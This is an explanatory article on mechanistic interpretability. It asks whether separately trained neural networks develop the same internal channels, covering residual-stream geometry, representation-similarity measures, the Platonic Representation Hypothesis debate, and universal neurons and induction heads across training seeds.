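# Do independently trained neural networks develop the same internal information channels?

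## What would it mean for two networks to share an internal channel?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network does its task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody decides in advance what the intermediate steps of the computation will represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by reverse engineering the trained network.

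Some of what researchers find in this way looks like a shared channel, a set of directions in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) through which some components pass information to others. In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported such a channel in their Claude language models and compared it with the "global workspace" of cognitive science. Whether other networks develop the same channel matters in practice. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) notes that when an internal structure recurs across models, researchers can apply insights from one model to models nobody has examined yet, and that otherwise they must start again with each model. However, "the same channel" and "other networks" can each mean several things.

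### Inside a transformer

Claude and most other large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At the start it encodes little more than which token stands at that position, and a stack of layers then updates it. Leaving out some details, Rai and colleagues write the update at position i and layer l as

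h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h is the residual stream, a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and f is the contribution of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer).

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head scores the current position and the earlier ones for relevance, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into next-token probabilities.

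Components can pass information to each other because their outputs are added to the stream. Suppose an early component detects that a passage is about France and adds s·u to the stream, where u is a direction and s a strength. A later component multiplies the stream by its own weights, say a vector r. Since the stream is a sum, the result contains the term s(r·u). If r points along u, the later component picks up the information about France. If r is at right angles to u, the term is zero and the earlier addition doesn't affect the result. "Writing" and "reading" in this literature refer only to this adding and multiplying.

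Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how layers communicate through the residual stream. The product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights, which they call "virtual weights", describes how far the later layer takes in what the earlier one wrote, even with many layers in between. Information stays in the stream until some layer actively removes it, and they saw hints that certain neurons and heads do this. Space in the stream is probably scarce, because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, there are therefore 100 times as many neurons upstream as there are dimensions to carry their results. But a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different components can use separate subspaces of the stream and not interfere.

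Elhage and colleagues call the whole residual stream a communication channel. Every transformer has a channel in this sense, because its designers put it there. The narrower, open question is which directions within the stream become a channel through training. A channel can consist of only a few directions. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, traced one mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to a three-dimensional subspace.

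### One reader or many

The simplest connection has one writer and one reader. Elhage and colleagues found a well-known example, the induction circuit, in a toy model. Suppose the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", has already appeared in a text, and the model now reaches "D" again. One attention head has recorded in the stream that "urs" came after "D" the first time. A second head, the induction head, reads that record and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. A third component could also read the record, but the circuit needs only this link.

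Many parts of a network can read the same content from a reusable channel and use it for different purposes. For example, a model may have to name France's capital, language or continent. It could keep a separate version of "France" for each lookup, each with its own private connection, or it could write "France" once in a format that all the lookups can use. Both arrangements give the same answers in ordinary use, so distinguishing them requires an intervention. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic report on Claude, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) illustrated reuse by replacing one "France" direction with the matching "China" direction, making the identical replacement for every question. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Other concepts did not all swap so cleanly.

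*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) provides an even clearer case, because it uses a network trained for the purpose. One source part stores who holds what. Three receiver parts store people's locations, colours and access rights, so a single message from the source implies a different answer at each receiver. When messages were transplanted from one input to another, two tests of how the receivers read them both held in 2,894 of the 2,926 outputs that changed. Intervening on one receiver did not affect the other two. Because the source and three receivers were laid out in advance, these results don't show whether ordinary training produces such an arrangement.

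### Global workspace theory

The idea of one medium with many readers has a longer history in psychology. Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. According to *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, the theory starts from the question of how a serial and very limited stream of consciousness arises from a nervous system that is mostly unconscious, works in parallel and has enormous capacity. The term comes from artificial intelligence, where a global workspace was a short-lived memory that let many specialised programs cooperate on a problem. In Baars's theory, the brain has many specialised processes running in parallel. Their outputs compete for a workspace of limited capacity, and whatever gets in is *broadcast* to all the other processes. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) illustrates the competition with an experiment in which people watching a video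 of a ball game fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. On this theory, the visual system may well process the gorilla, but the information loses the competition for the workspace.

In *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (1998), Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux gave the theory a biological form. They distinguished specialised processors (perceptual, motor, memory, evaluative and attentional) from a single workspace of heavily interconnected neurons whose long fibres link distant parts of the brain. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), Dehaene and Naccache added that people need consciousness to hold information over time, combine operations in new ways, and start intentional behaviour spontaneously. Later versions describe entry to the workspace as "ignition". *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious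 Access* set out to test an account in which a signal must first pass a threshold of strength and duration, and then a brain-wide assembly of neurons locks into a self-sustaining state. Not all neuroscientists accept the theory, and it has rivals.

Gurnee and colleagues borrowed the functional part of this picture. They looked for representations that a model can report in words, hold in mind on instruction, use in silent reasoning and pass to many different operations, and that make up only a small share of everything the model represents. A channel with these properties is "workspace-like". They do not claim that a transformer copies the brain's architecture. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, it broadcasts in one forward pass instead of through recurrent loops, and whether anything in it resembles ignition is unclear. They also take no position on subjective experience.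 The channel in Claude is interesting because nobody built it in. By contrast, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* describes a proposal by VanRullen and Kanai (2021) to connect separately trained vision and language networks through a purpose-built workspace.

### What "the same channel" could mean

Two networks share a channel in the loosest sense if each has a limited set of directions that serves the same functions, such as report and reasoning. Researchers can test for this in each network separately. The two channels may be in different places and encode information differently.

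A second reading also requires the channel to be in the same place in both networks. Because networks differ in their number of layers, researchers compare relative depth instead of layer numbers. Gurnee and colleagues express a layer's position as a percentage of the way through the model, as do Murphy and Brostow (2026) in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. Two channels are in the same place if they begin and end at similar percentages.

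The third reading concerns geometry. The raw numbers in two networks' residual streams are not comparable because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one can rotate a stream without changing what the model does, provided one also rotates every matrix that touches it. Suppose the rotation is R, a layer's output weights are W_O and a later layer's input weights are W_I. After the rotation, the output weights become R·W_O and the input weights become W_I·Rᵀ. Since Rᵀ·R is the identity, the product W_I·Rᵀ·R·W_O equals the original W_I·W_O, and every connection between layers is unchanged. Two networks could therefore do exactly the same computation and store "France" as entirely different lists of numbers.

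The two networks can still arrange their directions in the same way. In both, the direction for "France" may lie close to the one for "Spain" and far from the one for "carburettor", at similar angles. This is what "the same geometry up to a change of coordinates" means, and several scores measure it. Murphy and Brostow point out that rotations are not the only changes of coordinates that leave a network's function intact. Any invertible change at a layer, including one that stretches and shears the space, does so if the following layers compensate for it. Only rotations and reflections, with or without uniform rescaling, preserve the angles. So identical behaviour does not guarantee similar geometry, and if separately trained networks do have similar geometry, that needs an explanation.

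An even stricter claim is that the circuits match. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines a circuit as a part of the network made up of features and the weights that connect them. It defines a feature as a basic unit of what the network represents, usually a direction. Two models might arrange country names in the same way but use different circuits to look up capitals, with different kinds of attention heads doing the copying.

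In the strictest sense, two networks share a channel when each feature in one network has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs and has the same effects. For MLP neurons, one can even ask whether single neurons correspond, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons a "privileged basis", meaning a set of directions that the architecture singles out. The residual stream has no such basis, so comparing its entries one by one would be meaningless.

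Evidence that two networks share a channel in one of these senses does not necessarily show that they share it in another. Their geometry could match at quite different depths, or they could arrange their concepts alike but use them differently.

### How independent are the networks?

The smallest change researchers can make between two training runs is to change only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's starting weights. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained one small network on one task with 50 different seeds, which is cheap for a small network but very expensive for a model like Claude. Researchers can go further by changing the training data, and then the architecture, which can mean anything from adding a few layers to using a different design altogether.

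A change of developer usually alters all of these together. Murphy and Brostow compare 23 language models from five families, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with between 160 million and 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). These models are still only partly independent, since developers draw on much of the same public text and all five families are transformers. The last step is a change of modality, such as from text to images. Qwen3-VL, one of the models Murphy and Brostow study, processes images, but it was trained on images paired with text, so any agreement with a language model could come from the text. They therefore also test 19 image classifiers that were never trained on text and learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. However, people chose those categories, and the classifiers are also transformers.

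The significance of finding a shared channel, or of not finding one, depends on how different the two networks are. If two networks that differ only in their seed share a channel, the cause could be almost anything, because they have nearly everything else in common. If they don't share it, that is strong evidence that chance determines whether a network develops that channel. A shared channel between a language model and an image classifier would be striking, but its absence would have too many possible causes to be very informative.

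### Weak and strong universality

Researchers commonly use the terms weak and strong universality to describe how far networks converge. Bereska and Gavves define weak universality as the claim that common principles govern how networks learn to solve a task, so models arrive at analogous solutions, but their specific features and circuits can vary with the random seed, the architecture and other settings. They define strong universality as the claim that the same core features and circuits arise in all models trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques.

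The networks of Chughtai and colleagues make the difference concrete. One version of their task is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. A network can solve it by turning the two inputs a and b into waves of some frequency k and scoring each candidate answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when c is the right answer. There are 56 distinct frequencies, and any of them will do. Weak universality predicts that every network uses this wave method, or at least some method from one describable family. Strong universality predicts that they also settle on the same frequencies.

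Strong universality corresponds to the two strictest levels of sameness, circuits and features, while weak universality requires little more than a common kind of solution. Shared geometry falls between the two, and neither definition mentions it. Strong universality applies only to models with similar tasks, data and techniques, so it makes no prediction about a text model and an image classifier. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis does cover such pairs, because it holds that models come to represent the world in a shared way even when they learn from different kinds of data.

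## How can two networks with different internal coordinates be compared?

If neuron 5 in one language model responds to French place names, there is no reason to expect neuron 5 in a second model to do the same. Swapping neurons 5 and 12 in a layer, along with the matching weights in the matrices on either side, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The numbering is therefore arbitrary, and the random starting weights determine which neuron responds to what. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this as the lack of a natural correspondence between the hidden neurons of different networks.

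The residual stream can undergo any invertible change of coordinates M, as long as the later layers compensate. An activation h then becomes M·h, and the vector r with which a later component reads the stream becomes M⁻ᵀ·r (the transposed inverse of M, applied to r), so their product is still r·h. For example, if h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 2), the product is 11. Doubling the second coordinate turns h into (3, 8) and r into (1, 1), and the product is still 11. But the angles between activations change, as do the angles between reading vectors. Murphy and Brostow conclude that only the products are intrinsic to such a network. Comparing its angles with another network's would mean comparing two arbitrary choices of coordinates.

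### Why normalisation fixes the angles

Real transformers allow fewer changes, because each block normalises the stream before reading it. One common version, RMSNorm, brings every vector to the same length:

n(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of dimensions and ‖h‖ is the length of h. (The model also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which one can treat as part of the next weight matrix.) The next weights therefore receive n(h) instead of h. They can compensate for a change M only if some fixed matrix T turns n(h) into n(M·h) for every possible h.

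Doubling the second coordinate fails this test, even in two dimensions. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) keep their directions, so their normalised versions don't change, and T would have to leave both unchanged. Because T is linear, it would then leave every vector unchanged. But (1, 1) becomes (1, 2), which normalises to about (0.63, 1.26) instead of (1, 1), so no T works.

The general proof by Murphy and Brostow is short. If n(M·h) = T·n(h) for every h, then

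M⁻¹·T·h = (‖h‖ / ‖M·h‖) · h

The matrix M⁻¹·T thus turns every vector into a multiple of itself, which a linear map can do only if the multiple is the same for all vectors. So M changes all lengths by the same factor. It must be a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling, and so it preserves angles. LayerNorm, the other common version, first subtracts the average of the entries from each entry. It also permits adding the same number to every entry, since the subtraction removes that number and the addition leaves the reading vectors unaffected.

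For a transformer with normalisation, then, the function the network computes determines the angles, so it makes sense to compare them across models. But the argument applies to only one model at a time. It gives no reason, as Murphy and Brostow point out, to expect two separately trained models to have similar angles, so whether they do has to be measured.

### An example with three words

Imagine a model with a two-dimensional residual stream and a vector for each of three words. A second model has the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees. A third and fourth model have the rotated vectors stretched along the first axis, by factors of 2 and 4. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The matrix of cosines between a model's three vectors lists every pair twice and has 1s on its diagonal,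 so three numbers describe it.

| | Original | Rotated by 90° | Rotated, stretched ×2 | Rotated, stretched ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 2) | (−4, 2) |
| Spain | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |
| carburettor | (−4, 0) | (0, −4) | (0, −4) | (0, −4) |
| Cosine, France and Spain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Cosine, France and carburettor | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.71 | −0.45 |
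| Cosine, Spain and carburettor | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.71 | −0.45 |

Rotating all of a network's vectors together changes their coordinates but not the cosine between any two of them. Stretching the space unevenly can change the cosines so much that the vectors for France and Spain are each closer in angle to the vector for "carburettor" than to each other.

### Measures of resemblance

The oldest approach matches single units. For unit i in one network and unit j in the other, researchers record both activations on the same inputs and compute the correlation,

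r(i, j) = Σ (aᵢ − āᵢ)(bⱼ − b̄ⱼ) / √( Σ (aᵢ − āᵢ)² · Σ (bⱼ − b̄ⱼ)² )

where the sums run over inputs and the bars denote averages. Each unit's partner is the one with the highest correlation. In the example, the first unit takes the values 2, 2 and −4 in the original model and −1, 1 and 0 in the rotated one, and the correlation between them is 0. A search over all pairs would still find the match, because a 90-degree turn only swaps the two axes and flips a sign. After a 45-degree turn it would fail: the best partner for the original second unit correlates with it at just 0.28, although the three words have exactly the same arrangement as before. Stretching an axis, by contrast, has no effect on these correlations.

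Matching individual units is reasonable for MLP neurons because they have a privileged basis, but it is misleading for the residual stream. Murphy and Brostow report that early comparisons of networks trained from different seeds found few one-to-one matches even among neurons, although groups of neurons did span shared subspaces.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the need to pair up units. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it for comparing networks, with questions such as whether one architecture learns similar representations from different random starts. For each model, one computes the inner product of every pair of inputs, which gives a square table of similarities, and centres it. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, with each table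 treated as one long vector. If X and Y hold the centred vectors of the two models, one row per input, this works out as

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotation and uniform scaling leave the score unchanged, but, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes, other invertible linear maps do not. In the example, CKA with the original is 1 after the rotation, 0.97 after the twofold stretch and 0.66 after the fourfold one.

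Ordinary CKA can be high by chance, especially with few inputs. The three words of the original model can be paired with the three words of the rotated one in six ways. Only one pairing is correct, yet CKA averages 0.58 over all six. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. With m inputs, the average over random pairings is √(P_A · P_B)/(m − 1), where P is each model's effective dimension, a measure of how many directions its vectors spread over. In the example, both effective dimensions are 1.17, and dividing by 2 gives 0.58. With effective dimensions of 100 and 1,024 inputs, the average would still be about 0.10.

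The debiased form removes this baseline. It replaces each inner product between tables in the formula with an unbiased estimate, written HSIC_u:

CKA_deb = HSIC_u(K, L) / √( HSIC_u(K, K) · HSIC_u(L, L) )

K and L are the two similarity tables. The estimate leaves out the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and corrects for the small sample. Random pairings then score exactly 0 on average, with a typical deviation of √(2/(m(m − 3))) for m inputs, so the measure needs at least four inputs. Murphy and Brostow compare 1,456 words, for which the formula gives chance deviations of about 0.001. This is consistent with the ceiling of 0.002 they report for nearly all shuffled comparisons.

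Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses still less of the geometry. For each of m inputs, one finds its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B and counts how many appear in both lists:

overlap = (1/(m·k)) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

The score depends only on which items are in each neighbour list. In the example, with k = 1, France and Spain are each other's nearest neighbours in the original model. They remain so after the rotation and after the twofold stretch, even though the stretch reduces the cosine between them from 0.60 to 0. After the fourfold stretch, both have "carburettor" as their nearest neighbour, so their overlap with the original lists falls to zero. "Carburettor" is equally far from the other two throughout. Random lists overlap by k/(m − 1) on average, whatever the width of the models. The score can stay at 1 even when distances change a great deal. Shi and colleagues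 prove that a distortion that keeps all distances in the same order leaves every neighbour list unchanged but can bring CKA close to zero.

### Fitting a map between two models

Other methods fit a map from one network's activations to the other's and ask how well it works. In model stitching, the first layers of network A feed into the later layers of network B through a trained connecting map S, and the measure is the loss of the combined network,

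loss( B_late( S · A_early(x) ) )

on inputs x. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls stitching a rigorous test of whether two internal spaces are functionally interchangeable. A linear S can undo both the rotation and the stretch in the three-word example, so neither would raise the loss. That makes stitching informative about what B can use, but a poor guide to geometry. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, cite work from 2025 in which networks went on agreeing in function even though their internal representations were misaligned.

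Murphy and Brostow fit two kinds of map and compare them. The Procrustes rotation is the length-preserving map R that minimises the total squared error,

Σₜ ‖R·xₜ − yₜ‖², subject to Rᵀ·R = I

where xₜ and yₜ are the vectors of word t in the two models. The solution comes from one standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition. If YᵀX = U·Σ·Vᵀ, then R = U·Vᵀ. When the two streams differ in width, the map acts as a rotation only on the subspace that it can match. Ridge regression instead allows any linear map W, with a penalty on large weights:

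Σₜ ‖W·xₜ − yₜ‖² + λ‖W‖²

W can stretch and shear as well as rotate. As the penalty λ grows, W approaches a scaled copy of YᵀX, the matrix used to compute the Procrustes rotation.

The similarity score for the rotation, where 1 is an exact fit, is 1 for the rotated words, 0.97 after the twofold stretch and 0.84 after the fourfold one. An unpenalised linear map fits all of these cases perfectly. But a linear map in the plane has four free numbers, so it can carry any three centred points that don't lie on one line onto any other three, including the same words with their labels mixed up. A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that the networks match. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes how the quality of such a least-squares fit can serve as a similarity index. With as many dimensions as words, such an index would be nearly worthless unless the map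 were tested on new words.

If the rotation does nearly as well as ridge on new words, the two models differ mainly in orientation, at least in the part of their geometry that a linear map can transfer. If ridge does much better, the models must also differ by some stretching or shearing. Murphy and Brostow separate these two possibilities with a third map, which first evens out the spread of each model's vectors using only that model's own statistics, then rotates. Any improvement over the plain rotation must then come from unequal scales within the models. The gap can also be small because both maps are bad, so the receiving model's own vector for the word is needed as a benchmark.

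### From resemblance to causal effect

All the similarity scores so far measure how a model arranges its vectors, but they don't show how it uses them. Researchers can test this causally by mapping a vector from one model into the other and checking whether the second model's behaviour changes as predicted.

Murphy and Brostow do this by steering. They take the vector v for a word in the source model, compute δ = R·v, and add it to the receiving model's activations:

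h ← h + α·ρ·δ/‖δ‖

Here ρ is the typical length of an activation in the receiving model and α sets the strength, so a large δ has no advantage over a small one. The basic test is whether the push makes the receiving model more likely to produce the word. A more demanding test is whether it also has the right side effects. A push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", and the changes across thousands of other words should resemble those caused by the receiving model's own "dog" vector. In the experiments, the rotated vectors steer other models, though how strongly depends on the pair.

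Success in such a test means that the receiving model responds to the vector. To find out whether the model normally passes information along that direction, researchers must remove the direction and see what the model can no longer do. The stitching results also show that a causal match does not guarantee a geometric one.

### Controls

A score of 0.6 is impressive if chance gives 0 and worthless if chance gives 0.58. The usual way to find out is to shuffle the labels, so that "France" in one model might go with "carburettor" in the other, and to compute the score again many times. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a calibrated score,

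s_cal = max( 0, (s − τ)/(s_max − τ) )

where s is the observed score, s_max is the highest possible one and τ is a threshold that at most about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. In their synthetic tests they use 200 shuffles. Fitted maps need the same treatment, with a fresh fit to the shuffled pairs. In the three-word example, the best rotation still scores 0.68 after France and carburettor trade labels.

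Shuffling removes every correspondence, including any that doesn't come from what the layers learned. Networks with untrained layers are a stricter baseline. Murphy and Brostow reset the blocks of ten language models to random weights but kept each model's trained unembedding. These models still agree far above the shuffled level, because each block only adds to the residual stream and the geometry of the unembedding therefore reaches the earlier layers even through random blocks. Only agreement above the level of these partly random models can be attributed to the trained layers.

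Testing a map on held-out words helps guard against one that has merely memorised the words it was fitted on. But a map fitted on "dog" will probably do well on "dogs" for trivial reasons, so Murphy and Brostow avoid dividing words with a common stem between the fitting and test sets. For image classifiers, they also remove close relatives of the test classes using WordNet, a database that links words by meaning.

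### The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across text and images. The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured mutual nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10. More capable language models overlapped more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement. With CKA, they had found "a very weak trend of alignment", as quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

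Gröger and colleagues argue that two artefacts, one from width and one from depth, inflate the trend for larger models to look more aligned. For unrelated random data, the CKA score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of dimensions to inputs, and some models in this comparison had eight times as many dimensions as inputs. Huh and colleagues also reported the best score over all pairs of layers, and a deeper model has more pairs that could score highly by chance. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so they would look more aligned even if their representations had not converged.

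To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the image–caption pairs and searched again for the best pair of layers in each shuffle. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic claim, since matching the full geometry would imply matching neighbours.

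Koepke and colleagues doubt that the surviving agreement is strongly local. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a 1,024-item set, and in a set that small they may be only loosely related to the item. When the set was enlarged to 15 million items and the number of neighbours kept at 10, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, still far above chance. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the set, and overlap between models of the same modality persisted in both cases. For example, both kinds of model may place a car among other cars, but a vision model may place its photograph closest to cars in the same pose, while a language model places its caption closest to captions about the same make. This is good evidence that text and image models share broad categories but little of the detail within them. However, Shi and colleagues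 add that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as the set grows, which accounts for at least part of the fall.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the contrast between local and global measures because nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA differ both in scale and in whether they count distances. To separate the two differences, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. Overlap between the trees still trended upward after calibration, but the trend flattened when the lengths of shared links also had to agree. The paper concludes that relations converge globally and distances much less. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an item to its nearest neighbour, so most of the evidence for global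 convergence repeats a local test.

Shi and colleagues also question whether the calibration shows that global convergence is absent. The chance level of ordinary CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, so the layer with the highest chance level sets the threshold for the whole model, even if another layer matches best. If that threshold rises faster with model size than the observed score does, calibration can reverse a trend even though the representations are the same. For the first generation of Llama models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop from properties of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, calibration did not change the trend's sign. Global convergence between text and image models is therefore an open question. Debiased CKA avoids the shifting threshold because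 its chance level is zero at every layer, and Murphy and Brostow use it to compare layers at fixed relative depths instead of searching for the best pair.

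## Do separate training runs build the same neurons, attention heads and circuits?

Scores such as CKA compare whole layers. Two layers can have the same geometry even if different neurons and attention heads produce it, so a high score doesn't show that training builds the same parts each time. The strictest test compares runs that differ only in their random seed.

### Neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) credits the 2015 work of Li and colleagues on "convergent learning" with the finding that separately trained networks share subspaces but divide them up differently. Later studies, mostly of image models, had mixed results. One found "very low similarity" between networks with different starting weights, while another joined two networks with a linear map with little loss in performance.

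For language models, Gurnee and colleagues used five copies of GPT-2 that differ only in their seed. They took each neuron i in one copy, computed its correlation with every neuron in each of the other four over 100 million tokens of text, and kept the highest value per copy. With tens of thousands of candidates, the highest correlation can be large by luck. They therefore subtracted a baseline, the highest correlation with a randomly mixed layer in which each unit is a random weighted sum of the real neurons:

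excess(i) = average over m of [ max_j r(i, j) − max_j′ r(i, j′) ]

Here m runs over the other four models, j over the real neurons of model m, and j′ over its mixed units. A mixed layer carries nearly the same information as the real one, so the subtraction isolates the correlation specific to single neurons. A neuron counts as "universal" if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, one of a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI released for studying training. In GPT-2 small, it was 4.16%. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principled basis for the threshold. Still, neurons that recurred in one copy tended to recur in all of them. For universal neurons, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only 0.105 on average.

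Most universal neurons respond to something simple. Many are active only on one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical properties such as plurals, or to topics such as medicine.

Copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds develop the same kinds of neuron at the same depths, even though about 99% of the individual neurons have no close counterpart. Their weights show that from about halfway through the model, more and more neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Near the end, many neurons lower the scores of such sets instead. This pattern is nearly identical in all five copies.

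Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* by measuring five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. They used less text (5 million tokens) and judged each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
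|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of neurons that count as universal depends far more on the choice of threshold than on the amount of training. Most of the universal neurons had already formed by the first measurement, a quarter of the way through training. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers over 90% were.

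Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the other neurons hardly changed them. This is surprising because the other neurons make up about 95% of the total, and the result needs replication before anyone builds on it. Removing universal neurons had by far the largest effect in the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in the first two layers extend the model's encoding of single words. Removing universal neurons there may therefore damage the input to every later layer, which would explain the large effect even if universal neurons don't do most of the model's computation.

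### Attention heads

The best-known recurring component of language models is the induction head. In the "Dursley" example, it has to find the record that an earlier head left at "urs". When the model reaches the second "D", the induction head computes a query vector q from the stream at the current position i and a key vector k from the stream at every earlier position j. The score

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j

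determines how much weight position j receives. The query encodes "D" and the key at "urs" encodes "preceded by D", so this product is large and nearly all the weight goes to "urs". The head's output weights then turn the information there into a prediction of "urs".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which rules out phrases the model has memorised. When a token recurs, an induction head must attend to the token that followed it the first time and raise that token's score. The study examined 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Every ordinary model with more than one layer formed induction heads abruptly during training, the larger ones after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

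In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. The difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) and stayed there, regardless of model size. Ordinary one-layer models never made this jump, because an induction head needs a head in an earlier layer to record the preceding token. One-layer models did make the jump when the researchers changed the architecture so that each key also contains part of the preceding position's key. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all their ability to use earlier text.

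This is strong evidence that transformers of very different sizes arrive at the same behaviour, and small models trained on a second dataset, of books only, gave the same result. But Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so their results don't show how much varies with the seed. Their evidence for large models is also only correlational, because they ran the removal experiments on small ones. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that researchers still debate how directly induction heads contribute to learning from context.

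The same behaviour can also rest on different connections. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. At the second "D", an earlier head attends to the first "D" and copies its *position* into the residual stream. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This mechanism relies on a record of a position, stored at the second "D", whereas the usual one relies on a record of a token, stored at "urs". Both kinds of head pass the behavioural test, but a researcher looking for one kind of record would not find it in a model that uses the other. The variant is available only to models that add position information to the residual stream, which the 34 models did not do.

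Trott tested part of this circuit across seeds. He used PolyPythias, a set of repeated training runs of the Pythia models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For every head h, he computed the average weight that it puts on the immediately preceding token,

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1)

where A_h(i, j) is the weight from token i to token j and the sum runs from the second token to the nth. In all 36 runs, heads with high scores emerged after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all runs explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score over training. Two seeds of the same size had almost identical curves (an average correlation of 0.99), and even models of different sizes correlated at 0.95. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply.

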